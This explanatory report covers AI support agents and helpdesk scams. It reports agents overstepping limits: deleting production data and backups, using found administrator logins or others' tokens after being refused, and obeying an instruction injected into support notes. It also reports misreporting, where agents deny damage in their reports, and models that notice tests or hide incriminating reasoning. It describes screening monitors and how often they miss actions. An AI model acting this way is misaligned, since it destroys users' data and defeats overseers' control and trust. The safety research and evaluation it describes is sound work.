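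It is unclear how common these approaches are. One security company reported that 30% of the organisations it monitored had encountered a fake IT worker on Teams, but Redmond, in *Federated Chat Attack Hyped by IT Security Company Report* (2026), considers the report overblown. Microsoft has continued to add defences, including features against impersonation in meetings (Redmond, *Teams Protects Against Impersonation*, 2026).

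Microsoft suggests, among other measures, that employers tell employees how the real help desk makes contact and agree with them on a spoken phrase that an attacker is unlikely to know. A phrase shared by thousands of employees will probably leak eventually, but a ticket number that the employee looks up herself would be harder to fake because it is different every time.

### A legitimate agent under the same norms

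Suppose the employee with the missing shared drive gets help from her company's own agent. It asks for full control of her laptop, runs commands she can't read, and keeps its access after the drive is back. Even if it does the job well, it has broken three of the norms that would help her recognise a scammer.

An agent doesn't need full control to reconnect a drive. It could ask for permission to replace one shortcut, and the software around it could enforce that limit. Neowin lists blocking requests for full control as one defence against support scams, and a company that trains its staff to refuse such requests shouldn't have its own agent make them.

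A visible session is harder to define for an agent. IT departments routinely install updates in the background, so a hidden installation isn't in itself a sign of crime. Watching the agent wouldn't help the user much, because its commands may run too fast to follow. The user needs a sign that the agent is working, a button to stop it, and a plain-language record afterwards of what it did.

Plain explanations protect users less than they seem to. In five calls that Miramirkhani and colleagues had transcribed, the scammers spoke almost three times as many words as the researchers, and much of what they said was explanation. A user who can't read the commands can't tell whether an explanation of them is true. She also can't test a scammer's claim that hackers are to blame for stopped services. The agent should therefore say something she can check: "I will replace the shortcut to your shared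 drive. Afterwards you should be able to open last week's budget."

If the agent meets a login page, it should let the user sign in herself and never ask her to type a password into the chat. Payment could become a problem with agents that software companies sell to the public, because an agent that looks for faults and then offers a paid upgrade to fix them has the same incentive as a scammer to find something wrong. It could still report the fault during the session and leave any sale for another time.

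Ending an agent's access when the ticket closes leaves it less ready for the next fault. A reasonable compromise is to withdraw its permission to change anything but let it keep reading basic information, such as free disk space. The token that the agent at PocketOS found still worked long after people had stopped thinking about it. The employee should also get a message confirming that the access has ended, and be able to check this in the laptop's settings.

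### Whether agents teach the wrong habit

An employee who clicks "Allow" for an agent 20 times a week without harm may click it just as readily for a criminal. An agent that asks for too much may therefore cause harm beyond its own tickets, by making a scammer's request look normal.

People's habit of approving permission prompts indirectly supports the worry, as do the Teams users who continued despite clear warnings. But the opposite effect is also possible. Someone who always gets help inside one company app might find a phone call from "IT support" stranger than before.

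None of the scam evidence above tests either effect. Miramirkhani and colleagues made their calls years before companies used such agents, and the FBI's tables do not record whether a victim had used one. A company could run a fairly simple experiment by giving some employees an agent that asks for full control and others one that asks for narrow permissions. A few months later, a tester posing as the help desk would phone both groups. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other let the tester in, it would take about 700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Until somebody runs such a test, the harm is not established, though the possibility is a good reason for caution.

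### AI on both sides of the call

In 2025, for the first time, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI. Of these, 574 were about technical or customer support, with losses of $19.5 million. Only 1.2% of complaints in this category mentioned AI, accounting for 0.9% of its losses, whereas 6% of investment fraud complaints did. The count does not separate synthetic voices from chatbots or false advertisements. It is probably too low, since a victim who mistook a synthetic voice for a human one would have had no reason to mention AI.

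A cloned voice may be less useful here than in other frauds. The FBI's examples include a relative in distress and a company's chief executive, whose voices the victim might know, but few employees would recognise the voice of whoever is on the help desk today. A chatbot might change more, because these scams take a lot of labour. Miramirkhani and colleagues estimated that at least 11 people on average were answering each number they tested. A chatbot that could patiently keep up a 17-minute call would remove the limit set by staffing, though the FBI's figures do not show that this has happened.

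An agent looking for help can find the same fake support pages as a person. *By Hook or by Crook* (2017) searched for such pages over eight months and found more than 9,000 domains and 3,365 phone numbers connected with support scams, in both ordinary search results and ads. Many of the pages looked professional and made no threats, and these stayed online much longer than the threatening ones. The study did not test whether an AI agent would believe the pages.

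Checking the phone number would not have helped much at the time. Miramirkhani and colleagues looked up 1,581 scam numbers in popular phone-number databases, which together flagged only 27.4% of them. Some apps listed scam numbers as legitimate technical support, with good reviews. An agent that looked for a second source could have found one that wrongly confirmed the number was legitimate.

Agents may be better than people at resisting the false proofs that scammers commonly use, such as stopped services presented as evidence of a problem. A model trained on technical manuals has probably learned that stopped services are normal. But an agent receives a command's output as text, and a planted line announcing a virus would be mixed in with the real output. Agents can also pass on bad advice that nobody planted, as Amazon says one did after drawing on its outdated wiki.

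Two limits would contain much of the damage from a false page. The agent could take support addresses and phone numbers only from a list the organisation maintains, as a help desk does when it calls an employee back. The software around the agent could also prevent it from giving anyone else remote access, whatever instructions a web page contains. Otherwise, an agent that controls a laptop could let a scammer in without the user touching anything.

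### When the agent makes the first contact

The FTC advises people to hang up on any unexpected call about a computer problem, because it is a scam. This still works well for home users and carries little risk, since a real fault will still be there when they call someone they trust. Another FTC rule, "Don't give anyone control of your computer", was always too broad, because genuine technicians use remote access every day, and agents make it even harder to follow.

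Miramirkhani and colleagues argued that support scams should be easier for people to learn about than other security problems, because there are no exceptions to remember. A web page cannot detect a virus on a computer, so every page that claims to have found one is fraudulent. An agent installed on a laptop, however, can detect a failing disk. If it reports this in a pop-up and asks for permission to make repairs, users now have an exception to remember.

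Whether contact was unsolicited is a poor guide to whether an offer of support is a scam. Some victims ring the number on a pop-up or find a false support site in a search. In the Quick Assist cases the call was unsolicited, but a flooded mailbox made it seem like a response to a problem. A better test is who supplied the phone number, link or code. Microsoft's similar rule for Quick Assist is to accept a helper only after contacting Microsoft or one's own IT staff directly.

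A genuine agent can work within that rule if the company separates the notice from the repair. The agent may tell an employee that her disk is failing, but its message contains no link, phone number or code. She opens her usual support app, finds the ticket there, and starts the session herself. A scammer can copy the notice, but he can't put a ticket in the app unless he has already broken into the company's systems.

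Opening the app takes perhaps an extra 30 seconds. If the agent sends 5,000 notices a month, that adds up to about 42 hours of employees' time, a real loss but a small one compared with a ransomware attack. Some faults can't wait for an employee to open the app. Administrators can authorise those repairs in advance, so the agent doesn't need to ask her for access. The company can then tell its staff that, without exception, any request for access that arrives outside the app is fake.

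## Experiments on what agents damage and what limits the damage

Each incident so far happened only once, so nobody can say for certain whether a narrower login or a different backup would have changed the outcome. In an experiment, researchers can repeat the same mistake under different settings, as Kaya and colleagues did with databases in October 2026. They asked whether the damage from an agent's mistake depends mainly on the model, on a filter that checks its commands, or on the database engine (the software that stores the data and carries out the commands). They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the main runs.

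### Twenty-two mistakes with no model involved

The researchers built a fictional online shop with production and staging data, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a permanent loss whenever a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they tried to recover it.

In the first part of the study, a script made 22 mistakes on four engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The mistakes included deleting a table, changing every record in a table, and running a staging clean-up on production. The researchers repeated them with different permissions:

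- The out-of-the-box login is the one in the vendor's quickstart guide, usually a superuser that can do anything.
- The least-privilege login follows the vendor's security advice. It can change and delete records but generally can't delete whole tables.
- A command filter blocks commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. The researchers wrote a weak and a strong version, and also combined the strong one with least privilege.

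They also compared two recovery settings. One relied on what the engine keeps by default, and the other added the minimum backup the vendor documents.

With the out-of-the-box login and no added backup, 68 of 80 combinations of mistake and engine permanently lost protected records. With the minimum backup, none did. This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but the test was easy because the researchers made the backup just after loading the data and nobody did any work before the mistake, so a restore could not lose any. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data also left behind a superuser account that one of the mistakes had created, so it is worth checking the list of accounts too after restoring either database from an agent's mistake.

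Least privilege and the filter stopped different mistakes. The table gives the share of otherwise permanent losses that each prevented on the three engines with user accounts.

| Mistake | Least privilege | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting tables | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting many records | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many records | 0% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 100% | 67% |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 0% | 0% |
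| Using commands written to get past the filter | 0% | 0% |

The results probably overstate how well the filter works, because the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Each row is also based on only 3 to 12 cases.

The failure on the staging clean-up matters most for support work because it resembles what happened at GitLab. The least-privilege login could change records in both staging and production, so the engine did not block the mistake. A login limited to staging would have stopped it, but the researchers did not test one.

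### Small agents on support tasks

In the second part, live agents worked on nine engines in 9,468 trials. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are small enough to run on one laptop. Most of the results cover the four models that did every task. Each agent had at most 15 turns, in which it could run commands, list what the database contained and write a final report. It had no backup beyond the engine's defaults, and the prompts never mentioned the trap in each task.

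Five of the tasks resemble ordinary support tickets. The last column leaves out SQLite, which has no user accounts.

| Task | Any permanent loss | Original records lost | Any permanent loss with least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up staging | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Free space on a full disk | 35% | 16% | 11% |
| Answer a question during a change freeze | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove everything except five named tables, with a backup stored beside them | 49% | 1% | 1% |
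| Repair a failing report | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the task with the five named tables, the agents mostly did what the prompt said. The list left out the backup, so they deleted it. The original orders survived, and a user might reasonably take part of the blame for the wording, but the shop would have had no copy to restore after the next mistake. The scope check described earlier would have caught the deletion if the expectation had mentioned backups.

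Agents did more damage to the original data when the disk was full. Many deleted the backup first because that was the easiest way to free space, and others emptied the audit log. As with the full laptop discussed earlier, the request did not limit what the agent could remove.

All 21 losses in the staging clean-up were on Valkey, an engine that keeps data in numbered databases. The researchers had put production in database 0, where every connection starts. They told the agents this, but in the clean-up and a similar reset task, agents emptied database 0 in 23 trials without first switching to staging. In another 15 trials, agents used a command that empties every database. On the SQL engines, connections did not start inside the production data, so forgetting to switch would only have produced an error. An administrator can likewise have an agent's connection start somewhere harmless.

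The change freeze produced the best result, with no changes to the data in 612 trials. But the agents only had to count cancelled orders, which they could do without changing anything, so the test is weak evidence about agents that have a reason to make changes. The agent at Replit had such a reason, because it was building an app when it broke its freeze.

In the repair task, five orders with negative totals were breaking a nightly report, and an agent could make the report run by deleting orders. The 4% figure understates how often agents did this, because it counts only protected records. In 19 more of the 612 trials with and without least privilege, agents deleted production orders but happened to spare the protected ones. Including these trials nearly doubles the number in which agents deleted or damaged real data.

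In another task, agents had to summarize recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order. On four SQL database engines, agents that read the note followed the instruction 35–48% of the time. This is worrying for a help desk, where much of what an agent reads comes from people whose identity nobody has checked.

### What the engines could undo

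Across all twelve main tasks, permanent loss with the default login ranged from none of 432 trials on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra had no permanent loss because it takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, not because the agents were more careful. They destroyed protected data in 14% of trials there, and the researchers restored all of it from the snapshots. The researchers added this recovery test after seeing their first results and ran it seconds after each mistake. ClickHouse also lets users restore a deleted table, but by default only for eight minutes, which is too short if nobody notices the loss right away.

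Two of the researchers' choices probably made other engines look worse than they would in use. They cleared MySQL's change log before each trial, although a real server might still have enough of the log to rebuild the data. They also chose where Valkey's production data went. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, agents lost only the backup copy. Counting only original records, the loss was 11% on Valkey and at most 7% on any other engine.

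The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With the default login, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% for one model to 16.8% for another. Agents that did poorly at ordinary tasks were still dangerous. A command that empties a database is much easier to write than one that corrects a single order. The agents completed only 8–26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, but they lost protected data in 17% of the trials with traps on Kafka and 19% on Valkey.

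### Uneven help from least privilege

Least privilege reduced permanent loss on six of the eight engines where the researchers could test it, but on most of them it mainly stopped agents from deleting the backup.

| Engine | Trials that lost original records, out of the box | With least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |

The narrower login worked on Valkey and Kafka because it withheld the commands that had caused nearly all the losses. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, an application normally needs to delete records, so the login allowed it. When these engines refused to empty or delete a table in the full-disk task, some agents deleted the table's records instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The same weakness of forbidding particular commands came up after the GitLab outage. Agents also sometimes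 used an administrator's login they had found in the data, mostly after a refusal.

Narrower permissions still look worthwhile because they lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most nine percentage points. On some engines, though, the agents were already failing so often that a further drop would have been hard to see.

### Missing reports and other limits

Kaya and colleagues found that at least 20% of damaging trials ended with no usable report of what the agent had done, in most cases because the agent had used up its 15 turns before writing one. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the damage, and in several they said they had emptied staging when they had emptied production. Reserving the last turn for a report would help with the missing reports, but someone has to compare the database before and after the trial to catch the inaccurate ones.

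The study has other weaknesses:

- The models were far smaller than the ones in most commercial agents.
- Only three of the seven hypotheses met their preregistered tests. Two did so largely because of how the researchers had defined the settings, and the third held only under a measure that counted changes the tasks had asked for.
- The researchers added many of the most useful analyses afterwards, including the one that separates original records from backups.
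- Repeating a trial with a different random seed gave the same result about 95% of the time, so 432 trials contain much less independent evidence than the number suggests.
- No person independently checked the automatic scoring.

The authors also develop LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and their team sells a related product. They disclosed this, published the trial records and sent a draft to the vendors, none of which reported a factual error.

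The findings about database engines and permissions will probably carry over to larger models better than the percentages will, because Cassandra, for example, takes its snapshot no matter which model sends the command.

### SABER and DBA-Bench

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Some projects contained hidden malicious instructions, and others contained a warning, in a file or a comment, that made an ordinary request unsafe. The remaining 186 tasks had no attacker, but the agent could do the job in a safe or a risky way, such as fixing one part of a database or resetting all of it.

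A run counted as harmful if the agent carried out or recommended an action the task listed as unsafe, or if it broke a general rule, such as one against leaking data. A language model then looked for harm that these checks had missed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs, at 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%. Even in the tasks without an attacker, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 60.2%.

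These rates leave out runs in which the agent failed harmlessly or refused when it had a safe option. Across all runs, Opus 4.6 caused harm in about 47%, finished safely in 31%, rightly refused in 8%, and failed harmlessly or refused needlessly in the rest. The exclusion keeps a useless agent from looking safe, but it also makes the reported harm rate higher than the share of all runs that ended in harm.

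Hu and colleagues define harm much more broadly than Kaya and colleagues do. Giving everyone access to a folder to clear a permission error can count, even if nobody opens the folder. For Qwen3.5-9B, which was in both studies, Hu and colleagues reported a harm rate of 78.6%, while Kaya and colleagues recorded permanent loss in 12% of its out-of-the-box trials. The tasks also differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

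DBA-Bench, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), is closer to a database administrator's job. Kaya and colleagues describe it as a test of leading models and specialised agents on 106 PostgreSQL faults, with penalties for unsafe behaviour. Kaya and colleagues based some of their scripted mistakes on its categories of scope violation, so the benchmark evidently treats going beyond the assigned task as a form of harm. Penalties help rank agents, but a total score can hide whether an agent lost points by failing to fix a fault or by damaging something. DBA-Bench also runs each fault only once per agent, so a rare mistake is hard to distinguish from a recurring one.

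### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests on realistic browsing and office tasks, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. OpenAI's examples include data loss, unauthorised transactions, excessive access and getting around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

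Another test gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for Astra. The test resembles what happened at PocketOS, where an agent met an obstacle and looked for more access.

A fall from 48% to 0% is too large to dismiss, but OpenAI designed the test after an incident of this kind, so it knew what to fix. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that models may notice when they are being tested. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on that reasoning, some of the fall could be due to misbehaviour going undetected.

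A LessWrong commentary, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, makes two further objections. The first is that Sol had been much worse at avoiding destructive actions than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which would make it easy to improve on. The second is that counts of flags on everyday tasks don't support broad conclusions about a model's alignment. This matters less for a help desk, which mostly needs to know how the agent behaves on everyday tasks.

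The independent studies can't settle the question, because the strongest models SABER tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Kaya and colleagues' database study tested no leading models. But both give reasons to doubt that capability alone brings safety. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed at far fewer of SABER's tasks than the older DeepSeek-V3, but its harm rate was higher (79.6% compared with 72.4%). In the database study, a 35-billion-parameter model lost protected data about as often as one with 4 billion. Any improvement in Astra therefore probably comes more from training aimed at this behaviour than from its general ability.

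### From laboratory rates to incident rates

The researchers chose tasks with traps, and most tickets have none, so these percentages are not the chance that an agent will damage something on its next ticket. In the database study's out-of-the-box trials, agents permanently lost protected data in 15% of the tasks with traps, but in only 2 of 1,296 trials of four ordinary tasks, and one of those two losses was probably a fault in the test software. This comparison slightly understates the damage in ordinary tasks. In one such task on Valkey, agents often deleted production customers instead of staging ones, but these deletions weren't counted because they didn't hit a protected record.

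To estimate its own losses, a company needs to know how many of its tickets contain a trap and how often it can undo the damage. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tickets a month, and one in 500 resembles the full-disk task. At a 35% loss rate, those 20 tickets cause seven losses. If working backups undo 19 losses out of 20, the company permanently loses data about once every three months. If one ticket in 50 resembles the task, the company permanently loses data three or four times a month. Only the 35% comes from an experiment, and that experiment tested a different model from the company's.

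Public incidents don't show how often agents cause damage. Nobody knows how many agents ran commands on production databases in 2026 without making the news, or how many losses companies didn't disclose.

Conditions in use also differ from those in the laboratory, in ways that can reduce or increase the damage. A person may be watching and stop the agent, and a sensible company keeps it away from its riskiest systems. But mistakes can have worse consequences. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) points out that a failed fix in a benchmark wastes one test run, whereas in the live system it studied, the only way to check a fix was to release it and watch the traffic. Recovery is harder too. Zhang (2026) notes in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* that rolling back a database does not restore the files, caches and other services that an agent also changed.

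Comparisons between settings are more trustworthy than the rates. When Hu and colleagues reran 100 tasks with two other harnesses, the average harm rate fell only from 70.5% to about 68%, and the models ranked in much the same order. An administrator can therefore take seriously the finding that withholding a command prevented data loss on Valkey, without assuming that her own agent would destroy data in 11% of its jobs if it had that command.

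Zhang also distinguishes a rate measured over many requests from a check on one particular result. If an agent damages data on one ticket in 10,000, that rate can't show whether it is about to do so on the current ticket. A dry run can, for example by listing the production database among the things to delete.

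## How products and developers apply these rules to agents

Commercial agents already have some of the safeguards that these incidents and experiments suggest. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent both investigate faults in cloud systems and repair some of them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) AWS (2026) released its agent for general use on 31 March and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. At first it could do little more than investigate and recommend. It has been able to make changes since 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, but only if customers switch this on.

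### What the two agents may do

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Resources, logs and metrics in the groups an administrator assigns | Resources, logs, metrics, code and deployment records in connected accounts |
| What it changes | Whatever its permissions allow, except deletions and the store for passwords and keys | In AWS accounts, only operations on AWS's list, and no deletions |
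| When it asks | Depends on the mode | Before every change |
| Whose permissions | Its own, or an administrator's for one operation | Its own, narrowed to the approved operation |
| What it logs | Each command, its trigger and its result | Each reasoning step and action, and who approved a change |
| How to undo a change | Left to the customer | It proposes rollback steps with the change |

In Review mode, the Azure agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Review is the general default, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous. The default for incident plans contradicts Microsoft's own advice to use Review for production incidents. A customer who tried the agent in chat, where it asked every time, could be surprised when it later makes changes without asking.

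Even in Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to Teams without approval unless the customer adds a separate check. That seems backwards for some actions, because sending an email is irreversible, whereas a service usually recovers from a restart within a minute.

Even the lower of Azure SRE Agent's two permission levels, Reader, allows some changes. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the container for a customer's resources. This lets the agent clean up after an incident, but a mistake could suppress the alert for the next one.

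When the Azure agent lacks permission for a repair, it asks an administrator to let it use their permissions for that operation. The agent at PocketOS should have asked for permission in a similar way instead of searching for a token. But a button labelled "Grant permissions" makes the missing permission look like a technical problem, when someone may have withheld it deliberately.

AWS limits each change more tightly. Its standard policy for the agent's role permits nearly everything outside identity and account management, but AWS says the role sets only the maximum permissions, in an explanation quoted in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026). After someone approves a change, the agent gets temporary credentials that work only for that operation on those resources. Crane wanted tokens restricted like this after PocketOS lost its database.

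Neither product will delete resources, even if an administrator approves. A person has to do that with their own login. This prohibition is sensible, but it doesn't cover every way to lose data. An update can overwrite a setting, and some of the agents Kaya and colleagues tested emptied a table when the database blocked them from deleting it. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* also lists a command the Azure agent can use to give somebody a new role. The command works only if the agent's own account may assign roles, which is a good reason to withhold that permission.

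The AWS and Azure logs provide different information after a mistake. AWS keeps a journal of the agent's reasoning and actions, which it says the agent cannot alter, so an investigator can read what the agent wrote before it ran a command. The Azure log records the exact operation and the condition that led to it, but the fields Microsoft lists do not include the previous value of a setting. If the agent raises the number of servers from two to eight, whoever reverses the change has to find the original number elsewhere.

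### A bad deployment, from alarm to rollback

Suppose a retailer updates its ordering system, and the new version changes the format of the messages it sends to the delivery system. The delivery system starts to discard them, so the warehouse receives no orders even though customers can still pay. AWS gives a similar fault as an example of what its agent can diagnose.

1. An alarm opens a ticket, and the agent starts investigating without waiting for anyone. It groups related alarms so that staff don't chase the same fault twice.
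2. It compares the errors with the deployment records and finds that they began just after the release. So far it has only read things.
3. It recommends going back to the previous version. It names the operation and the system it will change, and says how to reverse the rollback if that makes matters worse.
4. The agent pauses. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes two possible answers, approved or rejected.
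5. If the engineer on duty approves, the agent makes the change and checks that the errors have stopped.

In step 4, the timing makes the release a likely cause, but before rolling it back, the engineer needs to know whether it also changed the database. If it did, the old version may not be able to read orders saved by the new one, and the rollback could replace the delivery problem with a sales problem. She should also check that the target is production and that nobody else has started the same repair.

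After the rollback, she still has to decide what to do about that afternoon's orders. Messages will flow again, but the delivery system has already discarded those orders, and restoring the old code doesn't resend them. An agent that checks only whether the errors have stopped could call the incident resolved even though several hundred customers' orders haven't been packed.

Longer repairs give a person more chances to intervene. AWS's *Document history*, in documentation added on 2 December, describes plans that run one stage at a time, with ways to stop a plan and roll back its changes.

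The agent may also be unable to carry out the repair it recommends. Takayama tried it on two deliberately broken networks in August. In the first, he had removed a rule that let an application reach its database. The agent worked out a plan but could not restore the rule, because that operation was not on AWS's list of permitted operations. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. A list that permits only operations somebody has considered can block a reasonable repair, as it did in the first test.

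Before August, AWS's agent could not change infrastructure, which was one of the defences against malicious instructions planted in logs. A customer who allows the agent to make changes gives up part of that defence and relies more on the person approving them. If a planted log line has misled the agent, its proposal may still look convincing, so the engineer should check the evidence herself before approving a risky change.

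Microsoft's worked example involves a simpler fault. At 3:47 am an alert fires because a service is using too much memory. The agent finds that memory use has climbed for two hours and that a restart solved a similar problem in January, so it proposes another restart. An engineer clicks Approve, memory use falls from 94% to 42%, and the agent marks the incident resolved. Microsoft describes the agent as handling everything "while you sleep", but in Review mode someone has to be awake to approve the restart.

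Restarting the service is a good emergency repair, but the problem's return suggests that the January restart did not fix the cause. A careful technician would restart the service and open another ticket to find out why its memory keeps filling up.

### When the person in the chat is an employee

Ward describes help-desk agents that choose the steps to resolve a ticket and then carry them out, which frees staff for other work. The approval step in the cloud products doesn't fit this setting well. Only users with the administrator role can approve the Azure agent's infrastructure changes, and they presumably understand the effects of a restart. In a help-desk chat, the agent is usually talking to the employee making the request.

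An employee can approve a help-desk agent's action when it depends only on what she wants, such as replacing the broken shortcut to her shared drive. But her approval can't authorise access to the payroll folder or prove her identity when she wants a new password. The right approver therefore depends on the action, so the agent has to route each request accordingly. The software should choose the approver from the organisation's records, not from the conversation.

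### What developers tell their models

The products above add controls around a model. Developers also write down how the model itself should behave, and train it accordingly.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should act, sets rules for long independent work that an experienced technician would mostly recognise. The model should stay within an agreed scope, which includes what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. It should also keep side effects small, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and tell the user about effects that might surprise them.

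Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more weight to how much time an agent can waste waiting for a person. It says Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices easy to reverse. But Claude should take special care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the earlier comparison between the average loss from acting alone and the loss from handing over. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, it should report that instead of getting around a safeguard.

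Microsoft's draft code for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft gives little evidence of how the company's current agents behave.

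A rule like Microsoft's is right for an agent that gets an "access denied" message, but following it will leave more tickets unfinished. A company that judges its agent by the share of tickets it closes would reward the behaviour the rule forbids.

### Dispositions and limits

Training gives a model a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way, such as Claude's pause before it wipes a disk. An enforced limit is set by the software or permissions around the model and holds whatever the model decides, as when AWS refuses to run a deletion even after an administrator has approved it.

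A model's disposition to follow these rules sometimes fails. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 used access tokens that belonged to other people, although Anthropic doesn't want it to use other people's credentials.

Limits fail when an agent does something harmful that nobody thought to prohibit. Both cloud products ban deletions, but neither ban would stop an update that blanked every customer's address. A well-trained model might detect that the update made no sense. This is the best reason for even a company with strict permissions to care about a model's dispositions.

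Railway offers both kinds of protection to customers who use agents. Its "skills" are instructions that teach an agent how the platform works and what to check before a deployment, but an agent could ignore them. Its restricted environments stop ordinary team members from seeing a system's settings and logs. Abdelwahab also describes Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other members. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, it covered two actions, both about exposing services to the public internet, and disabling them would not have protected a database. Restrictions on ordinary members also do little if the agent runs under an administrator's login, so customers have to check what a limit covers and who it applies to.

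### Why approving every step wears out

Anthropic reported in its account of auto mode that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, so asking a person before every action may be less safe than it looks.

Most commands a programming agent runs are harmless, so a user who read every prompt closely might still approve nearly all of them. The 93% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people were careless. But close reading is hard to keep up when the answer is almost always yes. At a minute per prompt, an engineer who gets 60 prompts a day spends an hour confirming mostly what she would have allowed anyway. After a few weeks she will probably read only the first few words before approving.

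A company could test how carefully its staff read approval requests by occasionally inserting a harmful one that the software won't run. If staff approve half of these, the approval step is catching only half of the obvious dangers.

Microsoft suggests running the Azure agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, after which customers can switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to Autonomous. If an administrator approves everything out of habit, the agent will have a perfect approval record, and the switch will remove its only reviewer. Even four weeks may include only a few restarts. Records of whether the repairs worked, and whether anyone had to reverse them later, would be better evidence than approvals.

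### Screening actions automatically

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to screen the agent's actions. The agent can read files and make ordinary edits inside the user's project without this check. For riskier actions, such as running commands, the second model first does a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reviews it more carefully. When the model blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software turns to the user.

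Anthropic published error rates for the whole process:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from real use | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Let the action through | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Let the action through | 5.7% |

The quick judgement alone missed only 6.6% of the overstepping cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The 17% comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

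Even with a miss rate that high, screening could make better use of people's attention. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need checking, and ten of them overstep. The screen would stop about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. If a company sent those 48 to an engineer, one in six would be a real problem, which would give her a reason to read them. The other two would go through unreviewed, which may be acceptable on a programmer's test machine but not on a bank's production database. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

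Willison objects that a screen built on a language model is unpredictable by nature. He would rather run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses they can reach. A sandbox does give a firmer guarantee, and it would contain most programming mistakes, but it helps less with troubleshooting agents, whose job is often to change the live system. For them, a screen makes most sense as an addition to narrow permissions and soft delete.

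In the mistakes Anthropic describes, the screening model often identified an action as dangerous, found something in the conversation that looked like consent, and did not check whether that consent covered everything the action would do. Grigorev made much the same mistake at DataTalks.Club.

### What companies say they want

*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports a survey in which 90% want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, while 77% say their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 67% gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because most respondents wanted AI to propose the work and people to oversee the important decisions.

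Pogorelec does not give the survey's sponsor or sample size, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Companies that sell IT tools often pay for such surveys, and many of them would benefit from a finding that customers want autonomy but lack the groundwork for it.

Technical specialists in the survey favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and they rated their organisation's data less highly. They work with that data every day and would have to repair whatever an agent broke, though they may also be protecting their jobs.

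Only 17% of respondents had a unified view of their networks, applications, devices and cloud systems, and 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how well their AI agents perform. This lack of oversight is a reason to keep a person at the approval step, as Pogorelec argues, but it also makes that person's job harder. An engineer who can't see which systems depend on a server, or how many of the agent's last 50 repairs failed, must rely mostly on the agent's own summary.
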